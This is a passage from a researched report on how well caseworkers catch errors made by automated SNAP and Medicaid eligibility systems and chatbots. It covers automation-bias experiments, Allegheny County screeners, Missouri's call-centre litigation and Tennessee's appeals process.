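After the test, participants estimated how often the suggestions had been correct. The average estimate was 76%, but individual estimates were almost unrelated to the accuracy of the suggestions each participant had seen (correlation 0.04). A navigator who had seen 21 wrong suggestions was about as likely to rate the chatbot highly as one who had seen none.

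Participants did not adjust their behaviour either, agreeing with the suggestions at similar rates whether the chatbot was good or bad, and at both the start and the end of the test. The best predictor of whether a navigator would accept the next suggestion was how often they had accepted earlier ones. Some tended to go along with the chatbot and others did not, but neither group seemed to respond much to its mistakes.

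Among navigators who saw suggestions, those with more years in the job did not score significantly better, and familiarity with the material had at most a weak effect. This casts some doubt on the assurance that experienced staff will catch errors, but the evidence is limited. Half of the participants had three years of experience or less, so few were highly experienced. The analysis also predicted overall scores and did not test separately whether experience helped participants resist wrong suggestions.

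The navigators who thought most highly of the chatbot scored best, probably because they followed its suggestions more often rather than because they had better judgement. Even the worst chatbot was right slightly more often than an unaided navigator, so anyone who followed more of the suggestions would tend to score higher, whatever their reason.

### How accurate a chatbot has to be

Gosciak and colleagues' figures for the 35 questions can be used to calculate a break-even point, the accuracy at which a chatbot's help exactly offsets its harm. The researchers did not calculate one themselves.

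Let U be navigators' accuracy with no suggestion, C their accuracy after a correct suggestion and W their accuracy after a wrong one. If the chatbot is right a share p of the time, navigators who use it will have an average accuracy of:

p × C + (1 − p) × W

The chatbot breaks even when this equals U, which happens at:

p = (U − W) / (C − W)

For easy questions, this is (75.0 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7), or 45.3 / 55.7, which comes to 81%.

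| | Gain from a correct suggestion, in percentage points | Loss from a wrong suggestion, in percentage points | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10.4 | 45.3 | 81% |
| Medium | 25.2 | 31.7 | 56% |
| Hard | 45.3 | 9.2 | 17% |
| All 35 | 34.9 | 19.5 | 36% |

On easy questions, it takes four correct suggestions to offset the accuracy lost from one wrong one. On hard questions, one correct suggestion outweighs almost five wrong ones, because navigators answered so few of these questions correctly to begin with. A chatbot that was right 75% of the time would raise navigators' accuracy on hard questions from 22% to 54%, but lower it on easy ones from 75% to about 71%.

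For comparison, a real chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers, built by the company Nava and since tried in a field pilot, got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right. It got 76% right when the researchers asked the same questions without answer options. Both scores are well above the break-even point for hard and medium questions, but only the first is above the one for easy questions. Nava's chatbot may do better on easy questions than it does overall, in which case it would help there too.

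The break-even points are rough because the researchers used the same unaided answers to calculate U and to label questions as easy or hard. Sometimes only about eight people had answered a question, so some questions will have counted as easy because those people happened to do well. This makes the 75% too high and raises the 81%. The 17% for hard questions is probably too low for the same reason. Restricting the data to people who passed the attention check gives 86%, 55% and 16%, so inattentive participants do not explain the pattern.

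The calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad. If a navigator wrongly tells an eligible family not to apply, the family may lose months of food assistance, whereas an ineligible family wrongly told to apply wastes an afternoon and gets a denial. A chatbot that mostly made the first kind of error would need to be more accurate than calculated here.

### Correct advice that went unused

Navigators also often failed to follow correct advice. Those whose chatbot was always right could have scored 100% by copying it, but they averaged 65% on hard questions. Navigators' overall accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was about 80% accurate, then began to level off. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and suggest that a lack of trust causes it.

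It may seem odd that the same people trusted the chatbot too much and too little. But both failures follow if they could not tell good suggestions from bad. Imagine a navigator who replaces her own answer with the chatbot's a fixed share f of the time, without regard to whether it is right. Her accuracy would then be:

after a correct suggestion: U + f × (1 − U)

after a wrong suggestion: U × (1 − f)

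With f at 55% and unaided accuracy at 38%, this model, which is also not in the paper, predicts 72% accuracy after a correct suggestion and 17% after a wrong one. The actual results were 73% and 18.5%. People who could recognise good advice would have adopted correct suggestions much more often than wrong ones. By calculation from the results on all 35 questions, navigators adopted about 56% of the correct suggestions that differed from their own answer, and 51% of the wrong ones.

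In this model, a navigator who cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and so adopts both equally often, benefits from the chatbot only if it is more accurate than she is, whatever the value of f. The break-even point should therefore equal her unaided score. The calculated break-even points of 81%, 56% and 17% are fairly close to the unaided scores of 75%, 54% and 22%.

This makes the two failures hard to fix together. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes might lower f, so that navigators reject more wrong suggestions but also more correct ones. Encouraging them to trust it would do the reverse. Navigators need a way to check individual answers. Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing verbatim passages from the policy manual for navigators to compare with the suggestion, and were testing this in further work. They caution that this depends on navigators having the time and motivation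 to check.

Gosciak and colleagues regard unused correct advice as the much larger problem, since chatbots are improving and will give fewer wrong answers. That is reasonable if the goal is to raise navigators' overall accuracy, but less reassuring if navigators are meant to catch the chatbot's errors. As errors become rarer, the value of a human check depends increasingly on whether people spot the few that remain. On these questions, navigators gave the right answer only 18.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, and a wrong answer 27% of the time when the suggestion was right.

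### How far this applies to eligibility workers

Eligibility workers usually have more SNAP training than navigators, who may have to cover a dozen programmes. Fewer than half of the participants said they knew CalFresh very well. A trained worker would probably get more of the questions right unaided, and might also be more confident about rejecting a wrong suggestion. But if a worker who could answer 85% of such questions alone followed advice as indiscriminately as the navigators did, any tool less than 85% accurate would make that worker's answers worse.

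There is also a limit to how much better eligibility workers could be expected to do, because the researchers based the questions on errors that state agencies had made in real cases.

The ban on outside help matters more. In their normal work, 63% of the participants used Google at least once a day, and 37% consulted a policy manual at least once a week. Someone who could look up the medical deduction might have rejected a wrong suggestion about it. Participants also typically spent under 40 seconds on a question. The experiment therefore measures what people can catch quickly from memory, which is less than they could catch with a manual and more time.

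Participants also had no case file. They saw a profile with a few facts, all true, and a suggestion that got the rule wrong. This resembles an error in the coded rules, where nothing in the file contradicts the result. The experiment is a poor guide to whether workers notice data errors, such as two weeks' pay entered as one week's, because a worker can notice those without remembering any rule.

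The experiment had no live clients, so navigators could not ask a follow-up question or hear an objection like the one Samantha Turner raised with TennCare's call centre. Nobody lost benefits when a participant got an answer wrong, which may have made participants careless, and 37% failed the attention check. But those who passed it did little better when the suggestion was wrong, answering 21% of those questions correctly.

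Other differences would make errors harder to catch in a benefits office. A chatbot's suggestion has no effect until someone acts on it, whereas an eligibility system's result stands unless the worker overrides it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Caseworkers in short-staffed offices also face time pressure.

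The Los Angeles experiment also tested only one form of automation bias, errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Every wrong suggestion was an explicit statement that a navigator could reject. The other form is errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. When TennCare's software failed to load the marker for a disability category, for example, workers saw no statement about that category. The experiment's results do not show how often people would notice such a gap.

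The experiment is strong evidence that caseworkers who know a rule may still fail to apply it when a confident automated suggestion contradicts it, but only weak evidence about how many errors eligibility workers catch on the job. The lack of a manual and case file would make errors harder to catch in the experiment, while the ease of rejecting a suggestion would raise the share caught.

### Experiments with other kinds of decisions

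Studies of other decisions suggest that automation bias is far from universal. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found it with four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to make judgements they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to examine each recommendation. All four studies that found none tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Studies that used a similar design but did find automation bias had much weaker evidence for it.

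The Los Angeles results fit this pattern only in part. The participants worked with SNAP applicants and the questions were about SNAP, yet wrong suggestions still had a large effect. Two possible reasons are that many of the questions were outside the participants' usual work and that they had nothing to check the suggestions against.

Training may help people resist bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed incorrect advice from an AI system in 9.0% of trials, compared with 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The gap could reflect military training or other differences between cadets and the public, since the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. Both rates are much lower than in Los Angeles, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the 9.0% is 143 cases out of a sample of 1,592 people, including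 those who received correct advice.

*'Just like I thought'* (2023) tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers with sound instincts may therefore be able to correct a faulty system, but a correct recommendation may not change the mind of an officer who is wrong, as happened with many of the navigators.

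Prejudice can also affect whether people accept wrong advice. Researchers gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, however, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. If benefits staff behaved like this, they would catch fewer of the wrongful denials that fit a stereotype.

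The police and teacher experiments suggest that benefits caseworkers may miss errors that match their suspicions, a risk that an overall correction rate would not show. A caseworker who already suspects that an applicant is concealing income has little reason to question a denial for excess income, even if the pay stub in the file contradicts it.

### The child-welfare screeners who overrode wrong scores

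The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarises hundreds of items of government data about a family in a risk score from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk that a child would have to be removed from home reached 18, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

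The county later found that some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, as if a family had no history when it did, so the score on the screen could be too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how screeners responded to wrong scores. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the screener saw. Their data cover 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, from both before and after the tool was introduced.

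Screeners took some account of the tool. After its launch, they still investigated about 45% of calls, but they chose different ones. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners also did not follow the displayed score blindly. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. If they had relied on the displayed score alone, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. Even when the fault had lowered a high-risk family's score by more than 12 points, screeners were as likely to investigate as when the tool displayed the mandatory label.

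The outcomes of the investigations are better evidence of whether screeners were right than agreement with the recalculated score, which is only a prediction. In the same group of calls, social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those with an underestimated score, and to only 15% of the rest. The screeners had apparently recognised real problems that the displayed score missed.

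Screeners did less well when the score was too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only among the highest scores, where screeners investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Screeners therefore overrode mistaken labels somewhat more often than labels in general, but they still followed most of the mistaken ones. Some of the families marked by mistake may have needed a visit anyway, because screeners had to consider more than the risk score.

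Screeners may have caught more of the scores that were too low because missing a child in danger has far worse consequences for them than ordering an unnecessary visit. In SNAP, the financial penalties create the opposite incentive, so staff may look harder for overpayments than for eligible families the system has turned away.

### Why the screeners did better

Screeners had information that did not come from the tool. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was correct even when the tool had read it as zero. They could correct for a wrong score without realizing it was wrong, by giving more weight to something alarming in the call or to earlier reports in the records than to the score. The Los Angeles navigators had only a question, a few facts about the client and a suggestion.

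De-Arteaga and colleagues also point to the screeners' training. The county had taught them to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. It is unclear whether screeners who started after the launch would do as well. An eligibility worker who has always had software to determine eligibility may have had little practice doing it without that help.

The tool displayed only a score, without an explanation or the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have helped screeners discover the fault, because a zero next to a family they knew well would have looked wrong. But they think a neat summary might also have persuaded screeners that they did not need to open the records. With only the score, screeners still corrected for many of the errors one case at a time, much as some eligibility workers did with the faults in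 automatic Medicaid renewals.

The study used past screening decisions, so it cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. For example, it has no comparison group of screeners without access to the records. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, although the results for the largest errors suggest that screeners coped with those too.

In benefits work, whether caseworkers have the same advantage depends on where the error is. A pay stub, or the questionnaire that Patrick Guyton's mother filled in, does not come from the eligibility system, so a worker can check the system's result against it. In Carlissa Caudill's case, the outside record was wrong, so a worker who looked it up again would have found the same mistake.

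## What keeps caseworkers from correcting errors

The experiments measured whether people notice a mistake, which is only one of the conditions for correcting it in a benefits office. The case has to reach a caseworker who can see the underlying data and recognise the error. The caseworker also needs the authority to override the result and software that allows it. Finally, the next automatic run, such as a renewal, must not undo the correction.

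Caseworkers correct an error only if all five conditions hold. If each condition held independently for 80% of wrong decisions, caseworkers would correct only 33% of them (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Training that enabled caseworkers to recognize every error would raise that share only to 41% if nothing else changed.

No one knows how often each obstacle prevents a correction. Workers' testimony, applicants' accounts and call-centre records can show only that a condition for correction sometimes isn't met, and how.

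### Missouri applicants who could not reach a worker

Some systems are designed to decide certain cases without a caseworker. *Error-Ridden Tech Plagues Millions of US Medicaid Recipients*, a KFF Health News investigation republished by Truthout, reports that Deloitte's bid for an Arkansas contract used the term "no-touch" for approving benefits "without any tasks performed by the State workers". A correct approval doesn't need a worker, but TennCare's software could also end coverage without one.

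Every SNAP applicant should get to speak to a person in an interview. Mary Holmes, a Missouri woman with throat cancer and a chronic lung disease, could not get one. In January 2022 she paid a relative to take her to a state office, where she applied and asked to be interviewed. Staff said they were not doing interviews and that someone would ring her. She answered the call two days later, but nobody came on the line. When she rang the state's call centre, a recording said there were 472 people ahead of her, and she waited two hours without reaching anyone. The next day there were 692 people ahead of her. In February the state denied her application because she had not completed the interview.

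Holmes and the advocacy group Empower Missouri sued the head of Missouri's Department of Social Services that month, and two other applicants joined later. In May 2024, Judge Douglas Harpool of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri ruled for the plaintiffs in *Holmes et al v. Knodell*. The state did not dispute that Holmes was eligible, so her procedural denial also wrongly excluded her.

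Missouri had federal permission to tell applicants to call for an interview instead of scheduling one. If an applicant did not complete the interview within 30 days, the eligibility system automatically denied the application, no matter how often they had tried.

Many callers never joined the queue. When the queue exceeded a set length, the phone system added two hours to the estimated wait. If the total ran past closing time, the system played a recording and ended the call, which the department called a "deflection". With an estimated wait of two hours, for example, the system would turn callers away from 2 p.m. onward, four hours before closing. The court found that deflections routinely began by about 2 p.m. in the first half of 2023.

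The alternatives had similar problems. An automatic dialler rang most applicants only once and never called back anyone who pressed a key to say they were busy. The state offered fifteen phone appointments an hour for all purposes, while the dialler's daily list usually had between 1,300 and 2,500 calls. Callers could learn about appointments only after joining the queue. Of 123 local offices, 19 had one employee and another 60 had two.

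KCUR's *Missouri's 'unacceptably long' call center wait times for food assistance* (2022) reports that in 2014 the department reprimanded a contractor because callers were waiting more than six minutes. By August 2022 the average wait was about an hour and a half.

### The ruling and the order that followed

Harpool found that Missouri had violated the federal SNAP law, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the constitutional right to due process. He considered it arbitrary for the state to deny every application that still lacked an interview on day 30, regardless of what the applicant had done to get one.

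The judge ordered monthly reports on the call centre. A year later, in *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, he wrote that the reports showed "no progress". The case was renamed because the department had a new director.

| | 2023 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | Over 50 minutes (July) | 50 minutes on the interview line |
| Calls turned away from the interview queue | 64,053 (July) | 50,488 |
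| Callers who joined the interview queue and hung up | 32% | 15,896, after 37 minutes on average |
| Denials for lack of an interview | Over 50% of denials (July) | 48.22% |

The 2025 order describes the 48.22% as a share of applications, but it is more likely a share of denials, because that is what Harpool had told the state to report. In 2023, the state denied almost 60,000 applications and renewals for this reason.

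Harpool required that 90% of callers wait no more than 20 minutes and that denials for lack of an interview fall to 20% of all applications. The second target may be weaker than it looks. If a state denies 40% of applications and half of those denials are for missed interviews, it already meets the target.

The order also forbids the state to deny people for a missed interview if they have made reasonable attempts to complete one. Two deflected calls are enough, as are two waits of more than 15 minutes each. The state must therefore consider phone records, which the automatic denial had ignored, when it decides eligibility.

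Missouri replied that it was doing what it could with the money it had and that the plaintiffs' proposals would amount to micromanagement by the court, but it did not deny that the proposals would improve the service. Judge Harpool found it hard to accept that the state lacked resources when the federal government paid for all the benefits and half the administrative costs. His reasoning is somewhat weaker now because the federal share of administrative costs fell to 25% in October 2026.

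The Eighth Circuit appeals court, which covers Missouri, dismissed the state's first appeal in July 2024 because the court lacked jurisdiction, according to Justia's *Mary Holmes, et al v. Robert Knodell* (2024). The state then appealed both the ruling and the 2025 order, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025). Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit* covers the hearing. No decision was known by early December 2026.

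A similar case in Alaska went the other way. *Federal judge sides with state in Alaskans' lawsuit over SNAP delays* (Stone, 2026) reported that a judge ruled in late May against applicants who wanted to force the state to process applications on time. One of their lawyers, quoted in *Advocates Appeal in Alaska SNAP Delay Lawsuit* (Fowler, 2026), said the judge acknowledged that the delays were unlawful but found that applicants could not hold the state legally accountable. The applicants appealed in September. If the Eighth Circuit took the same view of the SNAP law, the Missouri plaintiffs could still rely on due process and disability law.

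### Why the queue feeds itself

Missouri estimated in early 2023 that it would need about 400 people handling only interview calls to answer 80% of them within two minutes. It had 200 to 300, who also dealt with general enquiries, online chats and texts. Daw and colleagues think the state probably used Erlang-A, the standard formula for queues in which some callers hang up. If so, even 400 was probably too few.

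Their own model covers the whole process. New applicants call and join the queue, and some get through while others hang up. Some of those who hang up try again hours or days later, and others never do. Callers who get through may have to call again with a missing document, and those who are approved return months later to renew.

An invented example shows why repeat calls matter. Suppose 100 people a day begin to apply, and staff can complete 80 interviews. In the long run, 20 people a day must give up for good, because otherwise the queue would grow forever. The number of calls depends on how many people who hang up call again. The table ignores renewals and missing documents to keep the arithmetic simple.

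| Daily figures | Nobody tries again | 60% try again | 90% try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Completed interviews | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Callers who hang up | 20 | 50 | 200 |
| Repeat calls | 0 | 30 | 180 |
| People who give up for good | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total calls | 100 | 130 | 280 |

When 90% of the callers who hang up try again, staff interview no more people than before, but the call centre receives almost three times as many calls. Long waits make people hang up, and their repeat calls make the wait longer for everyone. The Erlang-A formula leaves out these repeat calls, so every hang-up shortens the queue permanently. That may suit a business whose customers can go elsewhere, but people who need food assistance have no other supplier.

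Renewals add to the load. In the full model, an overloaded call centre loses this many applicants a day:

λ − c × m × g

Here λ is the number of new applicants a day, c is the number of staff, m is the number of successful interviews each completes a day, and g is the share of enrolled people who leave the programme before they have to renew. If g is a quarter, the average person needs four successful interviews over their time on SNAP, so 80 interviews a day are enough for only 20 new people a day. Longer periods between renewals raise g, which frees staff for new applicants.

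The average number of people on hold equals this daily loss divided by the rate at which a waiting caller gives up for good. When callers are more determined, the queue grows longer before enough of them quit.

Daw and colleagues fitted the model to daily reports from four Missouri call centres and calculated how many staff each would need to keep the average wait under a minute.

| Call centre | Actual staff | Needed according to Erlang-A | Needed when people ring again | Shortfall in Erlang-A's figure |
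|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 | 13 | 52 | 75% |
| 2 | 52 | 125 | 194 | 36% |
| 3 | 72 | 203 | 217 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 51 | 58 | 58 | 0% |

When the target was instead for fewer than 10% of callers to hang up, the shortfall at the first centre reached 84%. But that centre is weak evidence for the argument, because its staff could have handled about 840 calls a day at its average call length, and it received 228. They may have spent much of their time on other work, or the daily reports may count staff and calls differently. The second and third centres were overloaded, and their shortfalls ranged from 6.5% to 38.5%, depending on the centre and the target. The standard formula probably understates the staff needed, but the size of the error varies a good deal.

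Daw and colleagues estimate that only 623 of the second centre's 2,932 daily calls came from new applicants. The reports do not track individual callers, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how many people call again and how soon. The model also cannot calculate an individual applicant's chance of getting through within 30 days.

The researchers estimate that to bring waits under two minutes without more staff, Missouri would have to cut the length of calls by 75% or renew cases once a year instead of twice. With 50 more staff, halving the length of calls would be enough. Calls at the second centre averaged 22 minutes, so a 75% cut would leave between five and six minutes. Shorter calls would let more applicants reach a worker, but the worker would have less time to ask about a pay stub that did not match the income on the screen.

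### What the worker gets to see

A caseworker who opens a case can judge it only by what is in the file. Bianca Garcia, an eligibility specialist in Arkansas from August 2022 to October 2023, told KFF Health News that glitches kept enrollees from receiving the state's requests for information. Those enrollees lost their benefits because workers could not confirm that they were eligible. The file in such a case shows that proof is missing, but it may not show that the enrollee never received the request.

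Applicants can fill some of these gaps if the worker asks and they feel able to answer. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people about their dealings with SNAP caseworkers. All had faced at least one rejection. They also tried a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4o and a SNAP policy manual, and discussed a simulated rejection letter.

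Supportive caseworkers encouraged people to be open about their finances, while hostile or suspicious ones made them feel like criminals. When one man had no lease to prove his housing costs, his caseworker suggested another form of proof. That kind of help can prevent the software from wrongly denying someone. But another participant said a caseworker had introduced an error by falsely recording an income of tens of thousands of dollars.

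Participants complained about spending hours on hold and getting rejections so vague that they reapplied without knowing what to change. Several liked the idea of a chatbot that could explain a decision at any hour. One thought people would speak more freely to it because they would feel less watched. Others worried that AI would apply the rules too strictly, or wanted a person to conduct the interview because individual circumstances matter there. The participant who described the false income entry expected AI to be neutral but preferred to get information from caseworkers because of their experience.

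Five of the ten accepted what the chatbot told them without wanting to check it. If many applicants did the same, a chatbot that repeated an error in the state's decision could discourage them from challenging that decision.

The sample of ten is too small to show how common any of these views are. Jo and colleagues recruited through a Reddit forum about food stamps, and nine of the participants had a university or professional degree. They also chose only people the programme had rejected, who may have had worse experiences than most. The study does not establish which rejections were wrong.

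### Training, time and recognising the error

Even a caseworker who has the right facts must recognise that the result is wrong. The Los Angeles navigators often failed to notice when a chatbot gave a confidently worded wrong answer. Testimony from benefits offices points to poor training and pressure to work quickly as other reasons.

In Nebraska, health clinics and advocacy groups told KFF Health News that the new Medicaid work requirement had caused many problems, which they blamed largely on poor training and too few staff. The state's health department called the rollout very successful. State officials and their consultants had said the May 1 start date was hard to meet. State documents list $8.2 million in contractor costs over two years for the Medicaid changes, covering two companies the state uses to add staff. This suggests the department knew it needed more people, but the complaints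 include no figures for vacancies, turnover or hours of training, so the scale of the staffing and training problems is hard to judge.

The Missouri court record shows that call-centre staff received twelve weeks of programme training, but none of it covered how to process a disabled applicant's request for help. Only three of the 129 slides in the department's civil rights course dealt with such requests, and none explained how to recognise one. Andrew Dallas, who has epilepsy and joined Holmes in the lawsuit, wrote on a SNAP form that he could not understand things as other people did and asked for help. A worker could not have learned from the income rules how to handle his request, and the state offered him no help when he next had to renew.

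Speed targets can also discourage workers from looking into details such as why an applicant missed a call. Virginia Eubanks, a critic of Indiana's automated system, writes that its private call-centre staff cleared backlogs by closing cases for "failure to cooperate", even when the person had hung up after 30 or 50 minutes on hold.

Policy can be unclear even to a well-trained worker. One applicant told Jo and colleagues that caseworkers needed a standard answer on whether money borrowed from a relative counts as a loan or income. If two workers would classify the money differently, neither can be sure that the software's result is an error.

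### Authority and software to change the result

Staff at Missouri's local offices and call centres had the same training and could do the same tasks. In principle, someone at the office Holmes visited could have interviewed her, but offices turned people away because they were short of staff. The court also found that the state had no system for keeping an application open while the applicant waited for an interview. A worker who knew that an applicant had been ringing for weeks might therefore have had no way to stop the automatic denial.

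Staff could act quickly when someone brought a case to their attention. During the lawsuit, the plaintiffs' lawyers gave the department the names of just over three dozen people who were struggling to get an interview, and it promptly scheduled one for each. Holmes was approved after she sued, and another plaintiff, Denise Davis, was approved after she joined the suit. These people had lawyers and were a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands denied.

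In Arkansas, Garcia said it could take weeks to fix errors in a family's details because the system "had a lot of bugs". Her account suggests that workers sometimes knew what was wrong but could not fix it in time. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Human Services replied that any large new system occasionally has problems and that the department had worked with its vendor, Deloitte, to correct them. Deloitte declined to comment.

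Steve Catanese leads a Pennsylvania union with about 19,000 members, including caseworkers who help people on Medicaid and SNAP resolve problems. He said the state's Deloitte-run system froze for hours and constantly produced errors that workers had to "duct tape and patchwork around". Kenneth Smith, who runs Deloitte's human services division, called the complaint about freezing "hyperbole" and said states own these systems and direct how they operate.

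Garcia described what she had seen over 14 months, while Catanese was speaking for his members, and his job is to defend their working conditions. Deloitte has just as clear an interest in playing the problems down. Logs of system outages and of how long corrections took could settle much of the dispute, but neither side cited any.

State audits support the general complaint about faulty software. Truthout reports that, according to Kentucky's auditor, staff and contractors identified roughly 600 defects within two months of the 2016 launch of a Deloitte-built system, and officials had to work through a backlog of 50,000 cases by hand. A 2017 audit in Rhode Island described a significant decline in the state's service. These findings make workarounds plausible, but they do not cover staff vacancies, turnover, or how many wrong decisions workers could see but not change.

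### Whether the correction lasts

A worker can correct an error in one case without removing its cause. Missouri argued that the lawsuit was moot because the plaintiffs now had their interviews and benefits. Harpool disagreed, because their next renewal would send them back to the same call centre. Dallas would also have to ask for help at each contact, since the department had no policy for carrying an accommodation over to the next.

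When TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, restored Michael Hill's coverage, it left him in the wrong category for another six months. An automatic check during that time could have cut him off again for the same reason.

Software could also undo a correction by reloading a wrong record from an outside database over the worker's entry. Neither the Missouri court record nor the testimony from Arkansas and Pennsylvania describes this happening, so how often it occurs is unknown.

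Colorado's experience suggests that even senior officials can struggle to fix errors permanently. A 2020 audit found errors in 67% of the notices it sampled from the state's Deloitte-run eligibility system. One notice, dated December 2019, asked for information by September 2011. The state increased its oversight and renegotiated the contract, and Deloitte gave it a $5 million credit towards further work. In 2023, another audit found problems in 90% of the notices it sampled, though the two samples may not be fully comparable. Deloitte declined to comment on Colorado. The 2023 audit attributed the wrong dates to flaws in the system's design, so a caseworker who corrected the deadline in one letter would have had good reason to expect a wrong date in the next.

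## Which errors appeals and mass re-checks reversed

When an agency reverses a decision, it usually admits that the decision was wrong, which testimony about faulty software alone cannot prove. Records of the reversal often also show who noticed the mistake. Medicaid caseworkers have made many of these corrections, but usually after an enrollee, a lawyer or a federal official pointed out the error.

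### How an appeal works

People who disagree with a Medicaid or SNAP decision can ask for a hearing before an official who took no part in making it. Each state sets the deadline for Medicaid appeals, up to 90 days from the notice. The state must then generally reach a final decision within 90 days, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2024), which audits federal programmes for Congress. SNAP households have 90 days to appeal, and the state has 60 days to decide.

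People who already receive benefits can keep them during the appeal if they act quickly. SNAP households must usually ask within the notice period, which can be as short as ten days, and the benefits stop anyway when the approval period ends. New applicants have no benefits to keep. The state can demand repayment from someone who keeps benefits and then loses the appeal. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that Carlissa Caudill put off treatment partly because TennCare told her she might have to pay for care she received during an appeal.

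Hagan (2020), TennCare's head of eligibility, describes its appeals procedure in a court statement, *Declaration of Kimberly Hagan in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motions for Class Certification*. An enrollee with a notice dated March 1 has until March 21 to appeal and keep coverage, and until April 10 to appeal at all. Clerks check the dates and pass the case to a resolution unit, whose staff look for clear errors and correct them even if the appeal was late. Cases then go through the legal screening that the court later ruled unlawful, and only those that remain reach an administrative judge.

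Staff in the resolution unit reopen files specifically to look for mistakes, which is close to the promised check by caseworkers. In 2020, 228 of TennCare's 724 eligibility employees worked on appeals, but they review a case only if somebody appeals.

A defective notice can prevent an appeal. If it goes to the wrong address, as the Davis family's did, the deadline may pass before anyone in the household knows about the decision. A notice that arrives can still be misleading. Michael Hill's sister read that TennCare had considered him for different kinds of coverage, believed this included the category he qualified for, and might have given up if she hadn't had a lawyer.

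TennCare also left two remedies out of its termination notices. Enrollees who returned a renewal form within 90 days of termination could regain coverage without a gap if they still qualified, and those with a good reason for appealing late could ask for an exception. Hagan said that mentioning these options might lead people to miss the ordinary deadlines. The court ruled that both omissions violated due process.

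TennCare did not excuse a late appeal solely because the person had not received a notice. Hagan argued that people who had not noticed the loss of coverage for 40 days probably had no medical bills from that time and could reapply. But a new application would not normally cover the missing months, because Tennessee had a federal waiver from backdating coverage. The court also rejected TennCare's policy on late appeals.

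### Tennessee's 147,897 appeals

Between March 19, 2019, and Hagan's declaration in late May 2020, people filed 147,897 appeals about TennCare eligibility, or about 10,000 a month. Of these, 80,855 concerned terminations. TennCare closed 6,910 appeals as late and granted 1,916 exceptions for good cause. It closed 776 of the termination appeals, fewer than 1%, because the enrollee had not identified a factual mistake.

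These totals count appeals filed and closed, not appeals won, so they can't be used to calculate a reversal rate. Even a count of "resolved" appeals would be hard to interpret, because TennCare could resolve an appeal without deciding whether the enrollee qualified. When someone lost coverage for not returning a renewal form, it could resolve the appeal by sending the form again by courier. Enrollees who had appealed before their coverage ended kept it for the time being, but would lose it if they didn't return the second form either.

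Hagan acknowledged that TennCare could not schedule every hearing within 90 days, so it gave priority to people who had already lost coverage. Hill's appeal took almost eleven months. GAO reported that a growing number of hearings in Ohio missed the 90-day limit. The state attributed this mainly to problems in one county.

Hagan wrote that 32 of the 35 original plaintiffs had kept or regained coverage through TennCare's normal processes, which included responding to letters from lawyers. She also wrote that every eligible person TennCare knew of was enrolled or being enrolled, but TennCare could not know about people whose applications it had overlooked.

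One of them was A.M.C., the girl the lawsuit is named after. The process that preceded TEDS had missed a 2018 application for her, and nobody appealed. In November 2019, an eligibility worker handling her newborn sister's case added A.M.C. as an applicant, a rare documented example of a worker stepping in without a request from the family. But the application then stalled over proof of income and residence. Lawyers wrote to TennCare on February 18, 2020. It approved her coverage two days later, found the 2018 application and backdated her coverage to October 2018.

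Other corrections did not last. In May 2023, TennCare told Curtis Amos that his coverage would end, and reversed the decision eight days later. It made and reversed the same mistake in June. In August, a worker ended his coverage despite both reversals.

### Mashaw's argument about appeals

In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that hearings are a poor way to keep welfare decisions accurate. Many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal, so hearings reveal only a small share of errors. Those who do appeal are not a representative sample, and a successful appeal may correct one case without removing the cause. Mashaw argued that due process should require agencies to check samples of their decisions routinely and fix the causes of the errors they found.

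His argument also explains why a high reversal rate can be misleading. Suppose a state ends coverage for 2,000 people, half of them wrongly, and every hearing reaches the right result. The invented figures below compare a confusing notice with a clear one.

| | Confusing notice | Clear notice |
|---|---|---|
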